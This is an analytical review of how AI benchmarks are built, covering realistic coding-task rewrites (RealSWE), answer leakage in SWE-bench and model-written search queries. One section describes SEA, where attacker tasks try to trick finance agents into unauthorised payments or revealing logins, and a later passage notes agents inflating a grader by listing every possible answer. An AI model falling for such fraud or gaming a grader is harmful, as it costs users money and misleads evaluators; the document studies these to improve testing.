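A reviewer who can only accept or reject adds no words, so the main concern is whether the review is independent of the draft. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this with labels instead of written text. Their 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination, and chose the themes that applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

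Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by only 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions, but they were no faster. (They took longer, though they also had to rate the suggestions.)

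The change raised GPT-4's own average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. The suggestions also made annotators agree with each other more, so high agreement can result from the shared suggestions. Choosing themes takes judgement, and reviewers who check facts against a specification may be harder to sway. But deciding whether a request sounds natural or is clear enough also takes judgement.

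The experts who reviewed DisasterBench for Chen and colleagues could see the workflow. A more independent check would show some reviewers only the description and ask them to write down what it requires. MIPLIB-NL's reconstruction test does something similar with models. Another option is to limit the new wording that needs review, as Kim and colleagues did in RealSWE by redistributing the original problem text without rewriting it.

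### Search queries from people, editors and models

*Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares text from several of these processes. Its benchmark, MAPLE, tests search systems for scientific papers with 2,095 model-drafted queries. A model first summarises a paper's public peer reviews and turns one of the points into a short statement of what a researcher might look for. It then reads five similar queries written by people and writes a new one in the same style.

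To test realism, Wei and colleagues showed researchers pairs of queries without revealing the source of each query. Two annotators judged which query a researcher would be more likely to type into a search box, and a third settled disagreements. Each comparison used 50 pairs. The last column shows how much the first two annotators agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

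| Comparison | First more realistic | Tie | Second more realistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE and human-written | 12% | 78% | 10% | 0.24 |
| MAPLE and human-edited | 30% | 58% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Human-written and human-edited | 26% | 60% | 14% | 0.19 |
| MAPLE and purely model-written | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.78 |
| Human-written and purely model-written | 82% | 8% | 10% | 0.61 |

Researchers compared human-written queries with queries from MAPLE, in which a model writes queries after reading human examples. They judged 39 of the 50 pairs (78%) to be ties, preferring MAPLE's query in six and the human query in five. This is encouraging for the method, but MAPLE had an advantage because its examples came from the same two collections as the human-written queries in the test. The result shows that a model can imitate those collections well enough that researchers rarely prefer either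 kind of query, but not that either kind matches what researchers type when nobody is collecting their queries.

Human-written queries rank highest in the table, human-edited ones slightly lower and purely model-written ones lowest, but the groups came from different datasets, so this order may not reflect the human role. GPT-4 drafted the human-edited queries from sentences that cite a paper, and experts then examined or edited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the purely model-written queries for another benchmark, as questions about single pages. Such questions are an odd way to search for a paper, whether a person or a model writes them. To measure the effect of editing, people would have to edit half of a single model's drafts and leave the other half unchanged.

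Wei and colleagues also had a model rate the style of MAPLE's queries, human-written queries and purely model-written queries. MAPLE's queries and the human-written ones were similar, with moderate detail and natural wording. The purely model-written queries were more formal and too specific, and they contained more separate conditions. This fits the annotators' preferences, but some of the extra detail may be there because the questions concerned single pages. The comparison did not include the human-edited queries, so it can't show whether editors remove the formality or the excess detail.

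### Tasks designed by people and by models

People can also decide what happens in a task and leave the wording to a model. He, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEA*, which tests whether AI agents can resist fraud while managing a user's money and accounts. The team designed 320 tasks from real fraud cases, with advice from anti-fraud specialists, and spent about an hour on each. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or reveals login details.

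For comparison, He and colleagues asked three models to design tasks. Against an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the human-designed tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best model's tasks. The success rate of the human-designed tasks rose with their intended difficulty, from 72.5% at the lowest of four levels to 94.9% at the highest. The models' tasks succeeded between 12% and 35% of the time at every level.

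He and colleagues conclude that human design is essential, but the people in their comparison had much more information than the models. The people had case histories, specialist advice and a detailed profile of the simulated user. The models received only the area of life, such as travel or shopping, and the difficulty level. One fault in the models' tasks was that they mentioned personal details missing from the profile, which is hard to avoid without seeing it.

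The human-designed tasks expose failures that the others miss, and their difficulty levels work as intended. But their higher success rate does not make them more realistic. Real fraud includes many clumsy attempts, and a benchmark made only of strong ones would overstate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. The comparison also used the most vulnerable of the 11 models in the main Chinese-language test. The same human-designed tasks succeeded only 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, which leaves much less room for a gap of this size.

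GPT-5.4 played the attacker in every conversation and worded the messages from the task's script, so the gap doesn't show that people write more convincing messages either. The human designers supplied the facts, the goal and the plan, which together are more like a hidden specification than a task description.

A second experiment in the same work suggests that information and feedback explain part of the gap. He and colleagues had GPT-5.4 design training tasks inside the simulated environment and revise them after seeing how earlier attempts went. After training on these tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent fell for 38.8% of the human-designed ones, down from 84.3%. The model's tasks must have had something important in common with the human ones. To find out how much the designer matters, researchers would have to give models the same case histories, profile and chance to revise that the people had.

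## Rewriting existing tasks to match real requests

If a benchmark already has working tests, its builders can bring it closer to real use by replacing only the task descriptions and keeping each problem, reference solution and grader. To do this systematically, they collect messages from real users, measure what information the messages contain and how users word them, and classify the existing descriptions the same way. They then cut and rewrite the descriptions until they match the measured pattern. The old and new descriptions are paired variants, so a consistent difference in scores must come from the text.

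RealSWE, the collection of programming task families from Kim and colleagues, follows these steps. Its problems come from two descendants of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks that professional developers checked by hand, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder tasks from larger projects. Its evidence about real users comes from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions.

### What developers type

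In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had chosen to install a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool stores the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and actions next to the code, and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026, the collection held more than 229,000 prompts from almost 18,000 sessions in 707 repositories, over three times as many sessions as in the first release in April.

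The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Requests to write new code and requests to debug made up 12.1% each, so a benchmark of bug fixes and new features covers only about a quarter of these developers' requests. Developers also tended to reveal what they wanted gradually. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

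These developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection also lacks sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because the tool saves a log only when the developer commits code. If vague requests fail more often, the collection contains too few of them.

Kim and colleagues used an early snapshot of 5,851 sessions. They kept the first message of each session if it asked for new code or debugging, which left 1,589 messages. They read these and found that more than half were not written by the user. A language model had written 542, other software had inserted or wrapped the text of 273, and 56 were unusable for other reasons, such as containing only a link. The remaining 718 are the study's sample of real requests.

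The 718 prompts include only what developers typed themselves, which makes sense in a study of how people write. But they are sparser than the full range of instructions that coding agents receive. The removed messages included 523 plans that Claude Code had drafted in its planning mode, and an agent received each plan as its task description.

### Sorting the information

Kim and colleagues divide the information in bug reports into five categories, which they took from GitHub's forms for reporting a problem. The table illustrates each category with an invented bug in a bakery's website and shows the share of real and benchmark bug reports that contain it.

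| Information | Example | Real prompts (427) | Benchmark tasks (845) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Checkout crashes when the basket is empty | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | It should send the customer back to the menu | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | Open the site and press Checkout straight away | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | Python 3.11 on Ubuntu | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | A customer told us on Monday | 26.9% | 47.8% |

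The information in a feature request falls into only three categories: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and additional information. Motivation appears in 8.9% of the 291 real feature requests and 96.1% of the 384 benchmark requests.

Across bug fixes and features, 88% of the real prompts contain only a problem statement or a problem statement with some additional information, compared with 7% of the 1,229 benchmark problems (Kim and colleagues had set aside two that were neither bug fixes nor features). Prompts with so few kinds of information can still be long, because an error message counts as part of the problem statement. A developer who pastes in a hundred lines of log and adds "fix this" has supplied only one kind of information. The real prompts average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four coding benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776.

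The study measures style on four dimensions: formality, sentence type, certainty, and whether the writer uses the first person. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled all the texts. It classed 86.8% of real prompts as casual and 51.3% as imperative, whereas it classed 94% of benchmark problems as formal and about 89% as declarative. Certainty and use of the first person showed no consistent difference. Casual and formal writing can be hard to tell apart, and two people who labelled a sample of the real prompts agreed on formality 82% of the time. The difference in formality between real prompts and benchmark problems is still too large to be explained by that much disagreement.

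### Building the task families

GPT-5.4 first removed headings left over from GitHub's forms, then assigned each line of the description to a category without changing a word. For SWE-bench Pro, the description included a list of requirements that the benchmark's builders had added to specify the behaviour the tests check. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the sorted text in the style most common in real requests, which is casual, confident commands that don't use "I". It had to leave code, error messages and file paths exactly as they were. One of the finished descriptions reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

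Kim and colleagues wanted to produce a version of every task with any combination of categories, so each original had to contain all of them. Only 302 did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, which the researchers could read from the software container in which the tests run. They added it to the original descriptions too, to keep the comparison fair. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checked all 403 candidates and rejected 22 because some text was in the wrong category. This left 381 families, with 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

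Two annotators checked samples of 100 tasks from each stage. The classification into bugs and features was right for 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra's scores matched the annotators' agreed scores for 97% of category assignments and 99% of rewrites. The annotators found only two flawed rewrites, one with slightly incomplete information and one with a slight change of meaning, and the model missed the incomplete one. This is good evidence that bad rewrites are rare, but two examples are too few to tell whether the model would catch them.

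The annotators also compared texts before and after rewriting, without knowing which was which. They judged the rewrite more casual in 82% of comparisons and closer to an imperative in 97%. They did not compare the rewrites with real prompts, so the result shows only that the style moved in the intended direction.

The standard version of the benchmark uses one description per family. About three quarters contain only the problem statement, and the rest also include the additional information, matching how often each type appears in SWE-chat. The descriptions match real prompts more closely in information than in style. Nearly half of the real prompts were not imperative, but the rewriting instructions push every description towards the same tone.

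### How the scores changed

Kim and colleagues ran seven models three times on each version of each task, using the same simple agent software. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch passed the tests, and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original text | Realistic text | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
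| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse, by an average of 6.4 points overall, 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. Most models also took slightly more steps and cost more to run, which suggests that they searched the code for details removed from the description and often did not find them.

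The only change in the ranking was that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo gained 3.7 points on Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least two of its three runs. By the average scores in the table, MiMo gained only 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues also selected this pair from 21 possible ones. The drop in scores is therefore much better established than the change in ranking, and neither ranking is a reliable guide for a buyer choosing between two models half a point apart.

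### Separating content from wording

With four of the models, Kim and colleagues first rewrote the style but kept all the information, then removed one category of information after another. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | Bug fixes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in a casual style and keep all information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Also remove everything except the problem statement and the desired behaviour or motivation | −1.8 | +0.7 |
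| Also remove the desired behaviour or motivation | −8.0 | −3.4 |

On bug fixes, nearly all of the loss comes from removing the description of the desired behaviour. Removing it lowered scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points across the four models, and the drop was statistically significant in each. Kim and colleagues also added this description to four other combinations of information, using the two DeepSeek models, and scores rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time. Reproduction steps and environment details made little difference on average, although GitHub's forms include fields for them and reporters often spend time on them.

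The bakery example suggests why. An agent can reproduce the crash by itself, but it can't tell from the code whether the owner wants an empty basket to lead to the menu, an error message or a greyed-out button. In a feature request, the problem statement already says what the software should do, so less is lost when it is shortened. The tests may also check details that the shortened request leaves out, in which case part of the drop in scores reflects unfair grading rather than weaker performance.

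The evidence about motivation is weaker. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did significantly worse without the motivation, losing 7.1 points. The other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points.

None of the eight tests of style alone found a significant effect. For bug fixes, the average effect is zero, so it seems safe to conclude that this particular change of tone does little. That conclusion is less certain for features, where the average loss of 1.8 points is about two fifths of the 4.5 points that these four models lost in total when the description shrank to a casual problem statement. The intervals around the individual results are also wide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so the test could have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice.

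### How far the results apply

RealSWE gives an agent a single message and doesn't let it ask questions. But developers in SWE-chat often add information after seeing a first attempt, so a task that an agent fails in RealSWE might have taken just one more message in a real session. *SWE-Together* (2026) keeps the later messages by turning recorded sessions into conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents should ask about the desired behaviour before they start. Their results support this suggestion, but they did not test it.

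They also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which might have worked out more from the code. But among the seven models they tested, the better ones did not show smaller drops. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 15% of its original score, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%.

The selection of tasks may matter more. Kim and colleagues show that the 381 selected tasks are not unusually easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them with the original text, compared with 63.0% of the 848 excluded tasks, and the selected tasks needed larger patches. But the selection favours complete descriptions, which contain the most information that a rewrite could remove. Every selected bug report contains the desired behaviour, while more than a quarter of all bug reports in the two benchmarks do not. The drop on bug fixes would probably be smaller across both benchmarks in full.

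The study also matched the overall mix of information without considering which tasks receive which descriptions. A developer may type one line for a simple repair and three paragraphs for a complicated one. RealSWE gives every task a sparse description, including tasks whose reference patches change hundreds of lines. If developers write more when a task is harder, the benchmark overstates how much they lose by being brief. Comparing the length and content of SWE-chat prompts with the size of the resulting code changes would help show whether they do.

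### Why another study found large effects of style

Kim and colleagues adapted their style dimensions from *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which reached almost the opposite conclusion. That study used models to rewrite benchmark questions in the voices of 1,200 invented people. Truong and colleagues started with 100 short descriptions, such as a taxi driver or a fan of light novels, and made 12 versions of each by adding an age, a level of education, a native language or a gender or sexual identity. They told the rewriting model to keep the key information and add nothing, then used another prompt to have a model check whether the correct answer still followed from the rewritten text.

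Ten openly available models answered the rewritten questions from three benchmarks, CoQA (finding facts in a passage), CosmosQA (common sense) and DS-1000 (writing data-science code). For comparison, a model also rewrote the questions in standard American English. Depending on the model, scores varied across personas by 27–55% on CoQA, 9–46% on CosmosQA and 43–80% on DS-1000. The average gap between the best and worst quarters of personas was 20% on CoQA, 11% on CosmosQA and 28% on DS-1000.

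Those percentages are relative to the original scores, some of which were low. Qwen-3-32b's accuracy fell five percentage points on CosmosQA, from 0.78 to 0.73, and six on DS-1000, from 0.18 to 0.12. These effects are still larger than those Kim and colleagues found for style.

Part of the explanation is that the persona rewrites changed content as well as style. In the example Truong and colleagues print in full, a woman describes the meals her neighbour brings her. The rewrite, in the voice of one of the lowest-scoring personas, changes "Shanghai" to "China", "last October" to "a while back" and an iPad to a tablet, and it drops the names Nicole and Lucy. A model can't answer a question about any of these details from the new text, however well it handles informal English.

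The check for missing answers was meant to prevent this, but it kept a passage if at least 75% of the questions still had answers, so some losses remained. Truong and colleagues report similar results when they dropped the unanswerable questions individually. This helps, but it also relies on a model to identify those questions, and Gemma-3-27b, whose results they present, accepted 13% of deliberately wrong answers in a trial. The check seems even less suitable for DS-1000, since a description of a programming problem doesn't normally imply one particular piece of code.

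On CoQA, models tended to struggle with the same personas, with an average correlation of 0.84. Truong and colleagues suggest that this is because training makes all the models favour formal writing, but lost information would also explain it, since every model will do worse if a persona's rewrites omit names and dates. Nine of the 14 personas that most consistently scored badly had "less than high school-educated" in their description, which may have led the rewriting model to simplify the content along with the language. Simple language doesn't distinguish the worst rewrites from the original CoQA passages, since both had a reading level of about eighth grade.

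The studies also made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues measured the average effect of one moderate change of tone and protected the technical content. Truong and colleagues compared the extremes among 1,200 voices, using older models that answered from the text alone, whereas a coding agent can open files and run programs to clear up a confusing sentence. Both findings could be correct for their own settings.

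Truong and colleagues also simulated how style could affect a model's place on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, and found that it could lower a model by up to 19 places or raise it by up to 14. The simulation changes one model's score and keeps the others fixed. In reality every model would face the new wording, and most of the ten models they tested moved by only one or two places.

### Clean rewrites and messy prompts

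Neither study tested the untidiness of real typing, because a language model produced both sets of rewrites. This matters because word-level changes, such as typos and misplaced spaces, can lower scores more than paraphrases do. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the most harmful change of each type lowered scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points to word-level changes, and six open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4. Opus lost 0.4 points to paraphrases by GPT-4o, and the open models lost at most 1.2. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to word-level changes but also 5.7 to paraphrases.

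Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its language. If so, GPT-5.4's casual rewrites in RealSWE may be easier to read than prompts that developers type in a hurry, and the finding that style has little effect may apply only to tidy casual English. Builders who want to add typos and non-standard phrasing should test them together. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, combined typos with phrasing typical of people who speak English as a second language. On closed-ended questions, the joint effect was usually close to or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but on open-ended tasks it varied between models.

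Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started from real chatbot messages instead of benchmark questions. They had a model translate Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they answered less fluent requests worse. Each additional point on a four-point fluency scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Zhou and colleagues count the relevance and development of ideas as part of fluency, so this effect also combines wording with content.

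### Using the real session itself

Some builders avoid having to imitate real requests by taking both the task and its wording from recorded use. CursorBench is an internal test at the company behind the Cursor code editor, and the research group Epoch AI says its tasks come from real sessions in the editor. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task consisting of a pasted error trace and the single word "fix". However, outsiders can't inspect CursorBench.

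Cognition, which makes coding agents, instead writes short descriptions for its own benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, they are a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. Each comes with the project's written guidelines on testing and style, so the agent has some of the background a human contributor would have.

Requests from real sessions usually need rewriting too. *RealClawBench* (2026) takes its tasks from the logs of OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to inspect projects, edit files and run commands. The raw requests may contain private details or depend on files that only the user had, so the builders rewrite each one to make sense by itself, and add a cleaned-up workspace and an automatic grader. They keep only sessions whose intent they can recover and whose outcome a program can check. This probably excludes many of the vaguest requests, which RealSWE tries to represent.

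*K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real requests to scientific agents, keeps the requests without reconstructing the workspace or requiring an automatic check. This preserves the mix of things people ask for, but the scores depend entirely on judges, whereas RealSWE can still run the original tests.

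## Descriptions that give away the answer

People who report a software bug often suggest how to fix it. If a benchmark uses such a report as a task description, the tested system may only need to copy the suggestion. This leakage tends to raise scores, whereas the missing information in RealSWE lowered them.

### How the answer gets into the text

Sometimes the writer already knows the solution and reveals part of it in the description. The baker's request for a plan that uses up all the flour and all the oven time lets the system find the answer by solving two equations, without using the profits, even though the request sounds like a harmless preference.

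In the original problem, the profits determine which supplies run out. If a cake earned £5 instead of £3, the best plan would be 35 cakes for £175, with more than half the flour left over. Nobody can know that the best plan uses up both supplies without solving the problem first, so the baker's request gives away part of the answer as well as the structure.

Harvested text can contain the answer because people wrote it to solve a problem, not to set a test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a bug report may include the intended algorithm, a maintainer's comment with the decisive condition, or a link to the finished fix.

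Answers can also leak when a model drafts a question from the document that answers it. The model may reuse the document's phrases, and a simple search for matching words could then find the document.

### Solutions in SWE-bench's bug reports

The best-known evidence of answer leakage comes from an audit of SWE-bench that began in 2024, when SWE-agent running GPT-4 led the open-source systems on the leaderboard, having solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025) describes how three developers examined the 251 patches that had passed every test according to the logs. They compared each patch with the project's own fix and read the issue and its comments.

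In one report about Django, a framework for building websites, the user explains that line breaks in a database query cause a bug and offers two lines of code that remove them. Aleithan counts this as a direct leak. In another, the user names a function and says the fix is to add the email address to it. Aleithan counts this as a hint because the user doesn't give the code, though a competent programmer would need little more.

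The developers also reviewed the same system's successes on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper selection of 300 bug fixes.

| | Full SWE-bench | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful patches | 251 | 54 | 112 |
| Solution given directly | 57 (22.71%) | 18 (33.33%) | 30 (26.79%) |
| Solution hinted at | 27 (10.76%) | 3 (5.56%) | 13 (11.61%) |
| Either | 84 (33.47%) | 21 (38.89%) | 43 (38.39%) |

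An earlier version of the audit put the total for the full benchmark at 32.67%, or 82 of the 251 patches, and later studies still quote that figure. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, it covers only tasks that one agent solved with one model. Nobody checked the tasks that the system failed, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all SWE-bench tasks that leak. If leaks help, they will be more common among the solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole.

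Aleithan also recalculated the system's score without the suspicious patches, and it fell from 12.47% to 4.58%. Leaks account for 3.7 percentage points of this drop. The rest comes from 62 patches that were wrong or incomplete but passed weak tests, and from 35 reported successes that were not confirmed in the logs. Counting every task with a leak as a failure is probably too harsh, because the system might have solved some of them without the leak.

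It is also unclear how many of these leaks the model could read. Aleithan writes that models receive both the issue and its comments, and the counts include leaks from both. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model receives only the original issue text and the code as it was before the fix, so a solution that a maintainer posted in a later comment can't help it. Later accounts can overlook this distinction. For example, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports the 32.67% as cases in which the issue description included the complete solution.

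Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) give a better estimate in *Agentless* of how often the descriptions themselves leak the answer. They used the issue description and the developers' patch to classify all 300 Lite tasks, including any that no system had solved. The description contained the exact patch in 4.3% of tasks and explained every step of the solution in words in another 9.7%. In 5.0%, it proposed a solution that differed from the developers' patch, so a system that followed it could fail. In another 10.0%, it lacked information needed to solve the task.

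Xia and colleagues then removed the tasks with exact patches, misleading solutions or too little information, which left 249. They kept the tasks that explain every step in words, so their cleaned set still contains leaks. The leading system's score rose from 43.00% to 45.78%, SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 18.00% to 16.87%, and the rankings changed only slightly. These small changes don't show that leaks are harmless, because the filter removed unfairly hard tasks along with unfairly easy ones. Among the remaining tasks, the systems that Xia and colleagues examined more closely did better on those whose descriptions gave solution steps.

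Whether a suggested fix makes a task invalid depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that it may be right to keep such suggestions if real users often include them. A score on those tasks would then indicate how well an agent carries out a user's suggestion, not how well it finds a fix from an ordinary bug report, which is what people usually take SWE-bench scores to show.

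By 2026, other problems had become more important for SWE-bench Verified. The top score had reached 80.9%, and in February OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The models it examined could also reproduce some patches or task details from memory. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the patch when given only a task's ID.

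*SWE-ABS* found that the tests were also too weak, so one in five solutions counted as successful was wrong. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but has since reported that frontier models' pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A leak can raise a score only on tasks that a system would otherwise fail, so leaks in the issue text matter less on both benchmarks now than they did when the best open-source system solved one task in eight.

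### Questions written from the document that answers them

Many companies and universities run chatbots that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. To test a chatbot before it has users, builders often give a model the documents and ask it to write questions that the documents answer. This takes little work, and the builders know which document answers each question. The resulting questions can differ from users' questions in several ways, not all of which give away the answer.

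| Difference | Example from a university chatbot | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | A question repeats phrases from the page on scholarships | Yes, if matching the words is enough to find the page |
| Guaranteed answerability | Every question has an answer somewhere in the collection | Only if the chatbot should also recognise questions it can't answer |
| Changed mix of topics | Few questions concern the timetable, which students ask about most | No, but the average score gives the wrong topics too much weight |

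*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model-written queries in a 2023 search test from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. The test has 51 queries from people, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older Google model. The model-written queries were longer, and search systems tended to score higher on them. The systems ranked in a moderately to highly similar order on both kinds of query, so the model-written queries were more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how well any one of them works.

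Length doesn't seem to explain the higher scores. Rahmani and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each query's length and difficulty. When people judged the results, systems still scored 0.059 higher on GPT-4's queries, on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, and longer queries had slightly lower scores. This estimate is less certain than it looks, because there are only 18 GPT-4 queries and the analysis treats different systems' scores on the same query as independent. Rahmani and colleagues also don't describe how the models generated the queries or measure how much wording the queries share with the passages, so the higher scores could come from leaked phrases or from clearer questions.

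They also report that GPT-based search systems benefited most from GPT-4's queries. They base this on comparing plots of the scores, and their statistical model has no term for this effect.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between model-written and real questions, in a study of a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed to answer. A typical model-written question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote things like "Timetable?" and "Session end date?" The model's questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' averaged 6.8.

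Only 165 of the students' questions had an answer on a specific page in the collection. The other 157, or 49%, depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too vague to match to one page. The model's questions were all answerable, so they would not reveal the weakness of a chatbot that always attempts an answer.

Kucia and Gawlik tested three search methods on the answerable questions. Two look for pages similar in meaning to the question, using different databases, and the third also matches keywords. The table shows how often the right page was among the top five results. The last row is a baseline that always returns the five most requested pages, whatever the question.

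| Method | Model-written questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Meaning (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| Five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | n/a |

No search method beat the fixed list on the students' questions. The list had an advantage because the chatbot had no usage logs yet, so the popular pages must have come from the test questions themselves. Even so, a builder who saw only the 89.6% would expect the chatbot to do far better for these students than a list of five links.

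The comparison excludes unanswerable questions, so they can't explain the drop in these scores. The drop also remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that the students' and the model's questions shared. The mix of topics differs between the two sets. Class schedules account for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the model's, and the academic calendar accounts for 7.5% of the students' and none of the model's.

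Shared wording is a plausible part of the explanation. Adding keywords raised the score on the model's questions by 4.7 points but did not change the score on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik attribute this to length, since a long question contains more keywords to match. They did not measure how many words each question shared with its page, so the effect of copied phrases is unknown.

Kucia and Gawlik also argue that the model-written questions would lead a builder to choose the wrong search method. The speed difference supports this, because keyword matching slowed the search without helping students. The accuracy difference, 54.5% versus 52.7%, is too small to matter because it amounts to three questions out of 165. The students' questions also came from a survey, and Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot.

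### Finding leaks

Reading every description beside its reference solution is the most direct way to find leaks. The SWE-bench audits suggest doing this for failed tasks as well as solved ones, and recording whether the solution is in text that the tested system receives.

Software can narrow down what people have to read. Aleithan built a detector from GPT-4 that labels an issue as a direct leak, a hint or clean, with a reported accuracy of 86%. A builder needs to know how many real leaks the detector misses, and accuracy is a poor guide to that because most issues are clean. On Lite, where Xia and colleagues found a complete solution in 14% of descriptions, a detector that never reported a leak would also be right 86% of the time.

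Simple text searches raise many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build and improve AI agents, used one to scan the files, model calls and event logs from seven tasks. The search flagged 348 possible leaks, but people who read them found that none was real. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they invented. The search was deliberately oversensitive, which is reasonable as long as someone reads the results.

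Trivial baselines can test for leaks that nobody has recognised. The builder withholds information that a system should need to solve the task and checks whether the score falls. For example, if the baker asks to use up all the flour and oven time, a system can still find the answer of 30 loaves and 20 cakes after the builder deletes the profits, so the description must contain too much information. For a bug report, the builder can provide the issue without the code.

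A high baseline score can have other causes. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) asks a model for a patch without giving it the issue description, and a correct patch suggests that the model remembers the task from training. A builder should run this check too, because a model that remembers the patch would also succeed when given the issue without the code. The five popular pages in the Warsaw study scored well because students' requests were concentrated on a few topics. A faulty grader can also inflate the score. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, overstated performance by 40% because it let agents list every possible answer.

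The strongest evidence that a passage matters comes from deleting it and scoring the system again. Aleithan tried this with another coding agent, AutoCodeRover running GPT-4o. Of the 94 issues it had solved, 64 contained a solution or a hint. After Aleithan deleted the leaked text, the agent still solved 39 of the 64.

That result suggests that many leaks are not decisive, but the experiment can't measure their effect precisely. It included only issues that the agent had already solved, and an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt at the same text. Aleithan did not rerun the original descriptions to see how often this happens. The deleted hints also included statements of the expected behaviour, and removing that information caused most of the loss on bug fixes in RealSWE. Saying what the software should do is part of describing the task, so some of the failures may come from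 incomplete descriptions rather than the loss of leaked answers.

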